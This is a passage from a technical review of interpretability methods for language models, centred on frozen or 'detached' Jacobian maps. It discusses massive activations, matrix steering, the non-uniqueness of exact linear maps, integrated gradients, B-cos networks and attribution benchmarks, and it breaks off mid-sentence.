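The link between massive activations and low rank in the detached Jacobian is an inference, because none of the studies of massive activations computed that Jacobian. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest direct evidence. It studies a matrix whose rows are the residual stream vectors of a prompt's tokens, and proves that one row with a very large norm forces the matrix to have one dominant singular value. When the researchers removed the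 first MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy of the singular values stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, compared with a fall to 0.02 bits in the normal model. This shows that massive activations cause low rank in the matrix of a prompt's vectors, but not that they cause it in the map that produces those vectors.

Researchers are still studying the details of the mechanism. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the large values to one layer and finds that their direction barely changes afterwards. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that one coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether the large values appear, and reports that part of an earlier explanation holds for only a few models. The argument about rank requires only that a few hidden units dominate and have similar directions, whatever triggers them.

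A large singular value for the first token doesn't mean that the token contributes much to the prediction. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors, which attention passes on, are much smaller than those of other tokens. Massive activations also can't be the only cause of low ranks, since Fernando and Guitchounts found low ranks using only the vectors of last tokens.

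### Controls that would separate the explanations

An analyst could distinguish between these explanations by recomputing the maps under different conditions.

| Change | If the rank stays near 1 | If the rank rises |
|---|---|---|
| Use untrained weights | Architecture and depth are enough | Training is necessary |
| Use random strings of tokens | Meaningful text is unnecessary | The rank depends on the text |
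| Prevent massive activations | Something else lowers the first token's rank | Massive activations lower it |
| Freeze the other MLP branch | The rank survives a different freezing choice | Part of the result comes from that choice |

Golden reports none of these controls. The second is the easiest, because it requires only new prompts. Decoding the singular vectors from random prompts would also help, since a reader can often find a theme in a list of eight words.

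Removing the massive activations from a trained model changes its predictions, so it would be better to compare models trained with and without them. Sun and colleagues trained suitable 7-billion-parameter models. Adding a normalization step to the output of each attention layer and MLP reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.8. Su and colleagues trained smaller matched models in which a gate on the output of each ordinary attention layer had a similar effect.

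Another test needs no new model. If massive activations cause the low rank, the first token's top right singular vector should lead to the same trigger direction in every prompt. In Qwen, where the first token is an ordinary word, this vector should change little when the word changes. If it varies with the word's meaning, the explanation is probably wrong.

### Steering with a matrix

Golden also used the maps to change what models write. The matrix comes from an intermediate layer $L$ while the model processes "The Golden Gate", for which it predicts "Bridge". For a new prompt, the method replaces the activation at that layer with a mixture:

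$$f_L=\lambda\,f_L(x_{\text{new}})+(1-\lambda)\,J_L^+(x_{\text{steer}})\,x_{\text{new}} .$$

The first term is the model's normal activation, and the second applies the Golden Gate matrix to the new prompt's embeddings. At $\lambda=1$ the activation is unchanged, and smaller values give stronger steering. The later layers then run as usual.

The published evidence consists of one example from each of three models, which Golden describes as pilot results:

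- Qwen 3 8B normally continued "Here is a painting of the" with a remark about a previous question. After steering, it described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco.
- Llama 3.1 8B, writing about a trip to Arizona, planned to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon.
- Gemma 3 12B, writing about a trip to New York, invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

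The paper doesn't give the value of $\lambda$ or the number of prompts tried. The formula also doesn't specify how to pair the steering phrase's matrices with the tokens of a longer prompt. The paper lists the Llama layer as 24 out of 36, although the model has 32 layers.

In Golden's view, the success of steering validates the claim that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. The examples do show that the matrix contains something related to the Golden Gate Bridge and that later layers can use it. They don't show that the matrix describes how the model computes its answer. If the matrix is close to rank one, then

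$$J_L^+(x_{\text{steer}})\,x_{\text{new}}\approx s\,(v\cdot x_{\text{new}})\,u .$$

The result always points along $u$, and the new prompt affects only its size and sign. The method then amounts to adding a fixed vector, which is ordinary activation steering. The model's own activation for "The Golden Gate" would supply a similar vector without computing a Jacobian. The matrix's exactness cannot explain why the steering works, because the matrix is exact only for the phrase that produced it and steering applies it to a different prompt.

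Golden reports no control for the steering test. The most informative control would add the activation from "The Golden Gate", scaled to the same length. If that worked equally well, the matrix would be unnecessary. Using a matrix from an unrelated phrase, or a random matrix with the same singular values, would show whether the effect depends on the Golden Gate matrix in particular. Each comparison would need many prompts, a range of values for $\lambda$, and a count of how many outputs are readable and mention the bridge.

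## Many different matrices reproduce the same output

The singular vectors and ranks that Golden reports belong to one particular matrix for each token. Infinitely many other matrices reproduce the same output exactly, and they can have different ranks and attribute the output to different inputs.

### More unknowns than equations

Suppose the input $x$ and the output $y$ each have $d$ coordinates. The condition $Ax=y$ consists of $d$ equations, but $A$ has $d^2$ entries. For a one-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, 3,072 equations constrain about 9.4 million entries. If $A$ is exact, then so is $A+B$ for any matrix $B$ that sends $x$ to zero, because

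$$(A+B)x=Ax+Bx=y+0.$$

The rows of $B$ can be any vectors perpendicular to $x$, which leaves $d(d-1)$ numbers free. Each additional prompt token adds 9.4 million entries but no new equations.

In two dimensions, let $x=(1,2)$ and $y=(4,3)$. We can add any multiple of $(2,-1)$ to either row of an exact matrix without changing the output, since $(2,-1)$ is perpendicular to $x$. All four matrices below map $x$ to $y$.

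| Rows of the matrix | First output: share of $x_1$ | First output: share of $x_2$ | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 1.6) and (0.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1 |
| (4, 0) and (0, 1.5) | 4 | 0 | 1.14 |
| (0, 2) and (3, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1.44 |
| (2, 1) and (−1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last matrix is a rotation multiplied by a constant, so its singular values are all equal. A matrix like this exists for any nonzero $x$ and $y$ of the same dimension, so matrices that map $x$ exactly to $y$ can have any stable rank from 1 to $d$. The output alone therefore can't explain why Golden's matrices have low ranks.

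The first matrix in the table comes from the formula

$$A=\frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}.$$

The matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the output, is exact for any function because $x^\top x=\|x\|^2$. It can be written down without seeing the network, and it would pass Golden's reconstruction test. But it explains nothing about the function, because it always divides each output among the inputs in proportion to their squares, here one fifth and four fifths. It is also the simplest exact matrix by two common standards, since no other has a smaller sum of squared entries or a lower rank.

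Control engineers have worked with the same freedom for decades. To steer a nonlinear system such as a missile, they write its dynamics $f(x)$ as $A(x)\,x$, treat the matrix as constant, compute a controller for the resulting linear system, and repeat as the state changes. Çimen's 2008 survey, *State-Dependent Riccati Equation (SDRE) Control*, explains that with one variable the factor is unique, because it must be $f(x)/x$. With two or more variables, any mixture $\alpha A_1+(1-\alpha)A_2$ of two exact matrices is also exact, and engineers adjust $\alpha$ to improve the controller. The survey also warns that the frozen system may be controllable when the real one isn't, or the reverse. The rank of a frozen map calls for similar caution, because it also depends on which matrix is chosen.

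### What the model's own weights rule out

Golden points out that the method reproduces the output of every layer, and of the attention and MLP modules inside each layer, as well as the model's final output. This is the best reply to the counting argument, which makes exact reconstruction look trivial.

This is not quite enough, because the empty formula also works one layer at a time. If $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are successive vectors in the network, we can give each step its own rank-one matrix. These matrices reproduce every intermediate vector, and their product is the rank-one matrix for the whole network:

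$$\frac{h_2h_1^\top}{\|h_1\|^2}\cdot\frac{h_1h_0^\top}{\|h_0\|^2}=\frac{h_2h_0^\top}{\|h_0\|^2}.$$

Requiring the frozen map to use the trained weights rules out this chain. Each linear step then keeps the matrix that the network applies to every input, so only the nonlinear steps leave any choice. An activation function acts on one number at a time, so its factor must be $f(z)/z$. Normalization divides the whole vector by one number, and if the frozen matrix must do the same, that number is unique too. These requirements remove most of the freedom in the counting argument.

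Some choice of matrix remains wherever the network multiplies two input-dependent signals. In a gated MLP, the analyst can divide each hidden unit's product between its two branches in any proportion without changing any intermediate vector. Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 hidden units in each of its 28 layers, so there are about 229,000 proportions to choose at each position.

Attention also multiplies two such signals, the weights and the values. In the earlier two-token head, the tokens were (1, 0) and (1, 1), their scores were 1 and 2, and the head combined the vectors (0, 2) and (1, 2) with weights 0.269 and 0.731. Instead of freezing the weights, we could freeze those two vectors, the keys, and the ratio of each weight to its score, and let only the query vary. The map is then

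$$\frac{0.269}{1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}(1,\,0)+\frac{0.731}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}(1,\,1)=\begin{pmatrix}0.366&0.366\\1.269&0.731\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the second token by this matrix gives (0.731, 2), the head's correct output. The first token now contributes nothing, whereas it contributes (0, 0.538) under the usual frozen map. The usual map is more natural because a head moves values between positions, but both maps are exact.

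A frozen map can also differ between two networks that compute the same function. Take $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3). If one hidden unit computes the product and we freeze its first branch, the map is (0, 2). Two units can compute the same function as

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

Both branches of each unit now receive the same signal, so freezing either one gives the map (1.5, 1). The first map attributes the whole output of 6 to $x_2$, and the second attributes 3 to each input.

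Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this a defect. They require implementation invariance, meaning that networks with equal outputs for every input should receive equal attributions, since training could have produced either network by chance. They show that LRP violates this requirement because it passes ratios instead of derivatives backwards through the layers, and the chain rule doesn't hold for those ratios. Frozen maps use the same ratios for activation functions. The disagreement between the two maps above is a defect if we want to explain the function, but not if we want to explain how one particular network computes it.

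### Averaging the Jacobian along a path

There is an exact matrix that depends only on the function. It is the average of the ordinary Jacobian along the straight line from zero to the input:

$$\bar J(x)=\int_0^1 J(\alpha x)\,d\alpha .$$

By the chain rule, $J(\alpha x)\,x$ is the rate at which $f(\alpha x)$ changes with $\alpha$. Adding up these changes gives

$$\bar J(x)\,x=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}f(\alpha x)\,d\alpha=f(x)-f(0).$$

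A bias-free transformer outputs zero when all its embeddings are zero, so this matrix reproduces the entire output without freezing anything. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same average in integrated gradients, which multiplies each entry in a row of $\bar J$ by the matching input coordinate. Integrated gradients can also start the path from another baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies the method with the Aumann–Shapley rule, which economists use to divide a shared cost.

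In a bias-free ReLU network, scaling the input by a positive factor doesn't change the masks, so the Jacobian is the same all along the path from zero to the input, and its average is the frozen map. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove more generally that if a function is homogeneous of degree $k\geq1$, integrated gradients from zero equal the gradient times the input, divided by $k$. One gradient evaluation then replaces the 20 to 300 usually needed to approximate the integral.

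The product $x_1x_2$ has degree two, so dividing its gradient by two splits the output evenly between the factors. Other paths from zero give the other splits. At (2, 3), increasing $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives the row (0, 2), and the opposite order gives (3, 0). Freezing $x_1$ or $x_2$, respectively, gives the same two rows.

Arcadia Science classes integrated gradients as an approximate method, in contrast to exact linear maps. For the bias-free ReLU networks in its genetic work, the two methods give identical contributions if the integration path starts from zero. In other networks, the contributions from integrated gradients still sum exactly to the change in output between the start and end of the path, apart from numerical error in the integral.

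Biases make the frozen map and the path average differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the frozen map attributes the whole output of 1 to the net bias. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the path average attributes the whole output to $x$.

The difference is larger in transformers, even without biases. For $\text{SiLU}(x_1)\,x_2$ at (2, 1), the path average attributes 0.980 to $x_1$ and 0.781 to $x_2$, whereas the even split gives 0.881 to each. Normalization has a much stronger effect. For RMSNorm at (3, 4) with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the two matrices are

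$$\text{frozen: }\begin{pmatrix}0.283&0\\0&0.283\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{path average: }\begin{pmatrix}1.498&-0.911\\-0.911&0.966\end{pmatrix}.$$

The frozen map and the path average both return (0.849, 1.131). The frozen map attributes the first output, 0.849, entirely to the first input, while the path average attributes 4.494 to the first input and −3.645 to the second.

These large numbers come from the start of the path. A short vector has a small denominator, so a small sideways change to it has a large effect on the normalized result, and only $\varepsilon$ keeps this effect finite. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ would barely change the output at (3, 4), but it would increase the matrix's sideways strength from 2.18 to 2.51. In a transformer, the path average therefore depends heavily on tiny embeddings that no prompt produces. Computing the full map for Llama 3.2 3B would also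 take 3,072 backward passes at each of 20 to 300 points, or about 61,000 to 922,000 in total.

### Networks trained to make the map readable

Instead of choosing between the exact maps of an existing network, researchers can build a network in which one of these maps is easy to interpret. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, did this for image classifiers. The matrices of ReLU networks summarize the computation accurately, they argue, but people find them hard to interpret and they score poorly in quantitative tests. Their networks replace each dot product with

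$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^\top x,$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length one. At $B=1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. At larger values the cosine acts as a gate, and holding it constant gives an exact linear map.

For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction and outputs 5 for any $B$. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs 3 at $B=1$ but only 1.8 at $B=2$. A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and equals it only when the weights align with the input. The training loss falls as the correct class's score rises, so training turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class. A larger $B$ increases the penalty for misalignment. The resulting matrix rows, displayed as images, resemble the objects the network recognizes.

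The conversion also removes ReLUs and batch normalization. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changed little:

| Architecture | Conventional | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Longer training brought the B-cos DenseNet up to 74.4%. The new units made training and inference up to 60% slower.

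To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the image of that class. The B-cos maps scored close to the maximum. In smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, raising $B$ from 1 to 2.5 clearly improved this score while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.4%. The map is exact at every value of $B$, including 1, so exactness can't explain the improvement.

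A B-cos network has more than one natural exact map. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the input, so each unit is homogeneous of degree one, and its ordinary Jacobian is also exact by Euler's identity. At the input (3, 4), a unit with weights (1, 0) and $B=2$ has the frozen row (0.6, 0) and the Jacobian (0.984, −0.288). Both give an output of 1.8, but the input contributions are 1.8 and 0 under the frozen row and 2.952 and −1.152 under the Jacobian. Böhle and colleagues included gradient times input, which uses the Jacobian, among their comparison methods. On the same networks, the frozen map located objects better, which is good evidence that two exact maps of one network can differ in quality.

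### B-cos language models

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two related text classifiers by removing every bias, replacing the linear layers with B-cos layers at $B=1.5$, and fine-tuning the models on three classification tasks. Like Golden, they hold the attention weights and GELU gates constant when computing their maps. BERT's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on news topics, 2.1 points on hate speech and 4.2 points on film reviews (from 94.06% to 89.85%). Extra pretraining raised the film-review accuracy to 91.75%.

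They scored explanations in two ways. The masking score is the average drop in the predicted class's probability after masking the tokens that the explanation ranks highest. The segment score comes from texts that join passages of different classes, and is the share of positive attribution that falls on the right passage. Higher is better for both. These are the results for BERT on hate speech:

| Model and map | Accuracy | Masking | Segment |
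|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos with $B=1.5$, frozen map | 78.64 | 59.66 | 77.57 |
| B-cos with $B=1$, frozen map | 78.07 | 57.19 | 70.18 |
| B-cos with $B=1.5$, gradient times input | 78.64 | 44.93 | 53.57 |
| Conventional, frozen map without the biases | 80.77 | 44.92 | 70.20 |

The cosine factor accounts for almost all of the segment score's improvement over the conventional model, but for only 2.5 of the 14.7 points gained in the masking score. The rest of the masking improvement comes with the other changes, such as removing the biases and using a different loss. Comparisons between models are also less reliable than comparisons within one model, because models can react differently to masked text.

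Wang and colleagues describe their B-cos explanations as consistently more faithful than those of other methods, though their results include at least one exception. On film reviews, a sampling method applied to conventional BERT had a segment score of 71.29, compared with 70.27 for B-cos. Five annotators rated explanations for 50 examples and found the B-cos ones easier to understand than those of three other methods.

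More alignment can make the model's predictions worse. Among hate-speech test examples containing the word "black", 49% had a positive label. Conventional BERT predicted a positive label for 53% of them, and the B-cos model did so for 57% with $B=1.5$ and 74% with $B=2.5$. The study covers only classifiers, so it doesn't show whether the approach works for models that generate text. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends B-cos networks to graph data and also distinguishes a formally exact map from one whose entries measure alignment.

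The training of Llama, Qwen and Gemma includes no comparable alignment pressure, so their maps being exact is no reason to expect readable rows.

### Criteria for choosing one map

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Exact reconstruction corresponds to only one of these axioms, completeness.

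A second axiom requires that an input the function ignores receive zero attribution. This is enough to exclude the rank-one matrix, which gives a share to every nonzero input. The matrix would pass many other tests, including implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues combine these requirements with linearity, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. They cite a theorem that only path methods satisfy all four. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that the source of this theorem considers only paths along which no input reverses direction.

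Sundararajan and colleagues use symmetry to choose among the remaining paths: two inputs with equal values should receive equal credit if swapping them never changes the function. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. But *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that an average over several paths can be symmetric too. For $\min(a, b)$ at $(1, 3)$, the straight path gives all the credit to $a$, while averaging the two orders of increasing the inputs gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. Symmetry supports an even split for the product $a\cdot b$, but it doesn't settle the split for $\text{SiLU}(a)\cdot b$, because swapping $a$ and $b$ changes that function.

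Stability is another possible criterion. If two prompts differ by one word and the model responds to them similarly, their maps should perhaps be similar. Wang and colleagues mention earlier projects that trained models to give consistent explanations, but note that adding this goal to the training loss doesn't guarantee consistency. Golden expects the detached Jacobian to change greatly a short distance from the input, but considers this less important for language models because real prompts use only a fixed set of embeddings. This addresses changes at points between embeddings, but not changes caused by replacing one word with another. Stability can't be the only criterion either, since the rank-one matrix also changes very little when the input and output change very little.

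The remaining criterion is agreement with interventions. Ameisen and colleagues and Arora and colleagues relied on it when they changed features or neurons and measured the effect. It can separate maps that reconstruct the output equally well, because those maps predict different effects when part of the input changes. Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms partly because they distrusted such tests. Deleting part of an image can produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

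## What the frozen map predicts when the input changes

In an intervention, researchers change the input, or something the model computes from it, and then measure the output. A frozen map can also be used to predict the output for the changed input, but it keeps the gates, denominators and attention weights from the original input. The error depends on how much those factors would have changed if the model had recomputed them.

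### The missing term

The network computes $f(x)=A(x)\,x$. If the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, the network recomputes the matrix and returns $A(x')\,x'$, while the frozen map returns $A(x)\,x'$. The difference is exactly

$$f(x')-A(x)\,x'=\big(A(x')-A(x)\big)\,x'.$$

For a small change $\delta$, the product rule gives the response of the ordinary Jacobian:

$$J(x)\,\delta=A(x)\,\delta+(D_\delta A)\,x,$$

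where $D_\delta A$ is the rate at which the entries of $A$ change as the input moves along $\delta$. Freezing keeps the first term and drops the second. In a bias-free ReLU network the second term is zero except where a unit switches. In a transformer it contains the changes in the activation gates, the normalization denominators and the attention weights.

Freezing the SiLU branch of $\text{SiLU}(x_1)\,x_2$ at (2, 1) gives the row (0, 1.762). The ordinary Jacobian is (1.091, 1.762), because it also includes the derivative of SiLU at $x_1 = 2$, multiplied by $x_2 = 1$. Raising $x_1$ to 2.1 increases the output by 0.109. The ordinary Jacobian predicts an increase of 0.109, while the frozen map predicts no change.

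The table gives predicted outputs at the original input and three changed inputs. The prediction from the ordinary Jacobian is the original output plus the Jacobian times the change in input.

| | (2, 1) | (2.1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 1.762 | 1.871 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary Jacobian | 1.762 | 1.871 | −0.420 | 0 |
| SiLU branch frozen | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 0 |
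| Sigmoid and other branch frozen | 1.762 | 1.850 | 0 | 1.762 |
| Even split | 1.762 | 1.806 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

With the SiLU branch frozen, the map predicts that setting $x_1$ to zero changes nothing, but the actual output drops to zero. The map is correct for any change to $x_2$ alone, because the frozen factor doesn't depend on $x_2$. With the other branch frozen instead, the map is correct when $x_1$ is set to zero and wrong when $x_2$ is. All three frozen maps are exact at (2, 1).

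The frozen map's error shrinks only in proportion to the input change, so making the change smaller doesn't reduce its relative error. The ordinary Jacobian's relative error goes to zero because its error shrinks faster than the change. Here the frozen map misses all of the effect of $x_1$, whether $x_1$ moves by 0.1 or 0.0001.

### Deleting and replacing tokens

Golden points out that prompts contain only a fixed set of embeddings, which is a fair defence of the map's errors between embeddings. No prompt contains a word 1% of the way from "bridge" to "tunnel", so a wrong prediction for such an input has no practical consequences.

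Users and researchers usually change prompts by deleting or replacing whole tokens, and these are large changes to the input. To be useful for predicting their effects, the frozen map has to be accurate far from the input where it was computed.

We can check the frozen map's predictions by hand on the two-token attention head from earlier sections. Its tokens are (1, 0) and (1, 1), its weights at the second position are 0.269 and 0.731, and its output is (0.731, 2). The frozen map attributes (0, 0.538) to the first token and (0.731, 1.462) to the second. If we read (0, 0.538) as the effect of the first token, we predict that deleting that token leaves an output of (0.731, 1.462).

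When we actually delete the first token, the second gets a weight of 1 and the output becomes (1, 2). The frozen map predicted that the second coordinate would fall by 0.538, but it stays the same. The first coordinate rises by 0.269, although the deleted token contributed nothing to it. The frozen map misses these changes because it keeps the original attention weights and so leaves out the attention that the remaining token gains.

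Deleting a token also differs from setting its embedding to zero. A zero vector still takes up a position. In this head it has a score of 0 and a weight of 0.119, so the output is (0.881, 1.762). The frozen map gives (0.731, 1.462) for both operations. In a full model, deleting a token moves the later tokens one position earlier, which changes their rotary angles and therefore more of the attention weights.

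The frozen map predicts the effects of some token replacements exactly. Changing the first token to (0, 1) leaves its score at 1, so the attention weights don't change, and both the head and the frozen map give (1, 1.462). Changing it to (3, 0) raises the score, and the map fails, as the section on attention showed. The map can predict the effect of a replacement if the new token attracts the same attention and sets the same gates and denominators as the old one. Checking this requires running the model on the new prompt, which already gives the correct answer.

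### Attribution tests with parts frozen and unfrozen

Frozen derivatives may rank the parts of a model usefully even when their exact predictions are wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly with layer-wise relevance propagation, because several of its rules amount to treating a gate, a denominator or the attention weights as constant and multiplying the resulting gradient by the input. Ali and colleagues' 2022 method freezes the attention weights, whereas AttnLRP, from 2024, propagates relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys.

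*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark has 12 combinations of task and model, with models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and indirect object identification (working out which of two people receives something).

Each example pairs a prompt with a second prompt that has a different answer. A method scores the input, every attention head and every MLP block by multiplying the difference between the component's values on the two prompts by a derivative. The researchers then keep the highest-scoring components and give the rest their values from the second prompt. Faithfulness is 0 when they replace everything and 1 when they replace nothing. The main score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components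 kept, from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking gets about 0.25.

That score can exceed 1, because keeping only some components sometimes strengthens the preference for the right answer relative to the full model. It also depends mostly on results with many components kept. The second score, compactness, gives more weight to small sets and counts only how often the right answer beats the alternative.

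| Method | Treatment of attention | Main score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Nothing frozen | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | Weights frozen | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP with attention unfrozen | Ordinary derivative | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| RelP with a sum-preserving softmax rule | Relevance passes through, total preserved | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| AttnLRP | Relevance passes through, products halved | 1.32 | 0.43 |
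| Expected gradients | Nothing frozen, random points between the prompts | 1.31 | 0.46 |

These are averages on the benchmark's validation set. RelP, the method behind the neuron graphs described earlier, clearly beats the ordinary gradient. Unfreezing attention raises RelP's average, and AttnLRP does much better still, with a higher main score than RelP on 11 of the 12 combinations.

Simply unfreezing attention raises the average score, but only three combinations improve, while eight get worse and one stays the same. On indirect object identification, the score rises from 0.25 to 1.41 in GPT-2 Small but falls from 1.11 to 0.41 in Llama. AttnLRP's larger gain depends on halving the gradient through the product of attention weights and values and through the query-key product. Following the full derivative through both factors of a product would count it twice, as it did for $x_1x_2$.

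The most informative result for frozen maps concerns the sum-preserving rule, which Arora and colleagues designed to conserve relevance through the softmax. It did worse than either freezing attention or using the ordinary derivative. Expected gradients, which freezes nothing and uses ordinary derivatives at random points between the two prompts, matches AttnLRP for the same number of backward passes. On this benchmark, then, including how the model behaves between two inputs helps more than making the contributions add up at one of them.

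The advantage also depends on what the method is ranking. Weak and strong methods disagreed mostly about whole MLP blocks rather than attention heads. For individual MLP neurons in Llama, on eight tasks about grammar and arithmetic, AttnLRP averaged 1.63 and the ordinary gradient 1.49. Arora and colleagues trained a ranking of whole components directly on the effects of replacing them and scored 2.06, which none of these methods reached.

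### Image transformers

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in image classifiers. Its method freezes the denominators, gates and attention weights, and adds a rule that gives positive weights extra influence to produce cleaner pictures. In one test, freezing attention preserved 0.82 of the total relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule. But on ViT-B, a standard image transformer, AttnLRP's rule located the object better.

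Their other results show even more clearly that relevance scores can look sensible while accounting for none of the output. When they applied AttnLRP's rules to EfficientViT-B2, which uses a different kind of attention, the relevance at the input added up to zero, but the highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 93% of images.

Shapley values measure the effect of changing an image by averaging the effect of adding one segment over many random orders of adding the segments. Across 50 images, the rank correlation with estimated Shapley values on Swin-T was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.19 for integrated gradients. On EfficientViT-B2, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.28. This is good evidence that scores from a mostly frozen model can track real interventions better than some scores from ordinary gradients. It isn't evidence for exactness, because the extra rule for positive weights makes HiLRP's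 scores on EfficientViT-B2 add up to only 0.35 of the output.

Deletion tests can also fail to distinguish between methods. Nishankar and colleagues computed a common measure, the correlation between a region's score and the drop in the output after masking it, for 118 combinations of model and method. The average correlation for every combination was between −0.072 and 0.085, while the typical spread between images was 0.23. They attribute this to the models being so robust that masking a region barely changes the prediction, which leaves little for a good explanation to predict.

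A 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which Arora and colleagues cite, gives another reason not to rely on sums. It covers methods whose scores add up to the output and whose scores for a sum of functions equal the sum of the scores for each function. Such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. Frozen contributions have both properties when the function is a sum of activations of single inputs. The problem appears even with one activation. At an input of −2, SiLU's frozen slope is 0.119, so the frozen map predicts that raising the input to −1.9 will increase the output by 0.012, but the output actually falls by 0.009.

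### A test with known genetic effects

Nobody knows in advance what a language model should have learned, which is a drawback when comparing a map with interventions on the model. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025), a project to which Golden contributed, avoided this problem by simulating the data. It tested whether exact maps from a trained network could recover the gene effects built into the simulation.

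The dataset contained 10,000 individuals, each with 64 genetic positions coded as −1 or 1. Five traits depended on these positions according to

$$P=\sum_i\beta_i x_i+\sum_{\text{pairs}}\beta_{ij}x_ix_j.$$

The additive effect $\beta_i$ applies to one position and the interaction $\beta_{ij}$ to a pair. Each position interacted with at most one other. Additive effects accounted for all of the genetic variation in the first trait and 12% in the fifth. The main test had no environmental noise, and both versions of each gene were equally common.

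Arcadia Science trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, leaky ReLU activations and no biases. The network explained between 97.0% and 99.7% of the variation in each trait among individuals outside the training set. The ordinary Jacobian of such a network already reconstructs its output exactly, so nothing needs to be frozen.

For one individual, the entry of the Jacobian for position $i$ should be close to

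$$\beta_i+\beta_{ij}x_j .$$

If the additive effect is 0.5 and the interaction is 0.2, the entry is 0.7 in individuals whose partner position is 1 and 0.3 in those whose partner position is −1. The average of the entry is 0.5, the additive effect, and its variance is 0.04, the square of the interaction. A collection of maps can therefore separate the two effects, which a single map can't do.

The averages over 1,500 test individuals closely matched the true additive effects for all five traits, though Arcadia Science acknowledges that a linear regression could have found these too. The variances are more interesting because they showed which positions took part in interactions without anyone having to test pairs. They followed the expected curve but were about 0.8 times the expected size. To find which positions interacted with each other, Arcadia Science compared each position's average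 entry across the four combinations of values that a pair can have. This also recovered the pairwise effects, but again moderately underestimated them.

The formula for the entries can't be exactly right in a bias-free network. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), it gives slopes of 1 and 1, which add up to 2, but the output is 1. The network can still produce the correct sum because all the individuals are vectors of the same length. If $I$ is the total contribution of the interactions to the trait, subtracting $x_iI/64$ from the entry for each position makes the sum equal the output. This correction is small for any one position and averages to zero across individuals, so it hardly affects the estimates.

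The success doesn't carry over directly to frozen transformers because it depended on the maps being true derivatives. Suppose a gated MLP unit computes the interaction $x_1x_2$. The variance of each entry should be 1.

| Map | Row | Variance for $x_1$ | Variance for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Jacobian | $(x_2,\ x_1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| First branch frozen | $(0,\ x_1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Even split | $(x_2/2,\ x_1/2)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

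Both frozen maps reproduce the output for every individual, but one omits $x_1$'s role in an interaction, and the other shows the interaction at half its actual strength. The ordinary Jacobian gives the right variances, but multiplying it by the input gives twice the output, so none of these matrices both divides up the output and measures sensitivity.

Averages are also harder to interpret for text than for the simulation, where positions were independent and took both values equally often. Words in a prompt depend on one another, so an average over many prompts mixes a word's own effect with the effects of the words that usually accompany it.

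### Averaging Jacobians over many prompts

The Jacobian lens also averages over inputs, but to answer a different question. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so in the current answer. For each layer $\ell$, the lens uses the matrix

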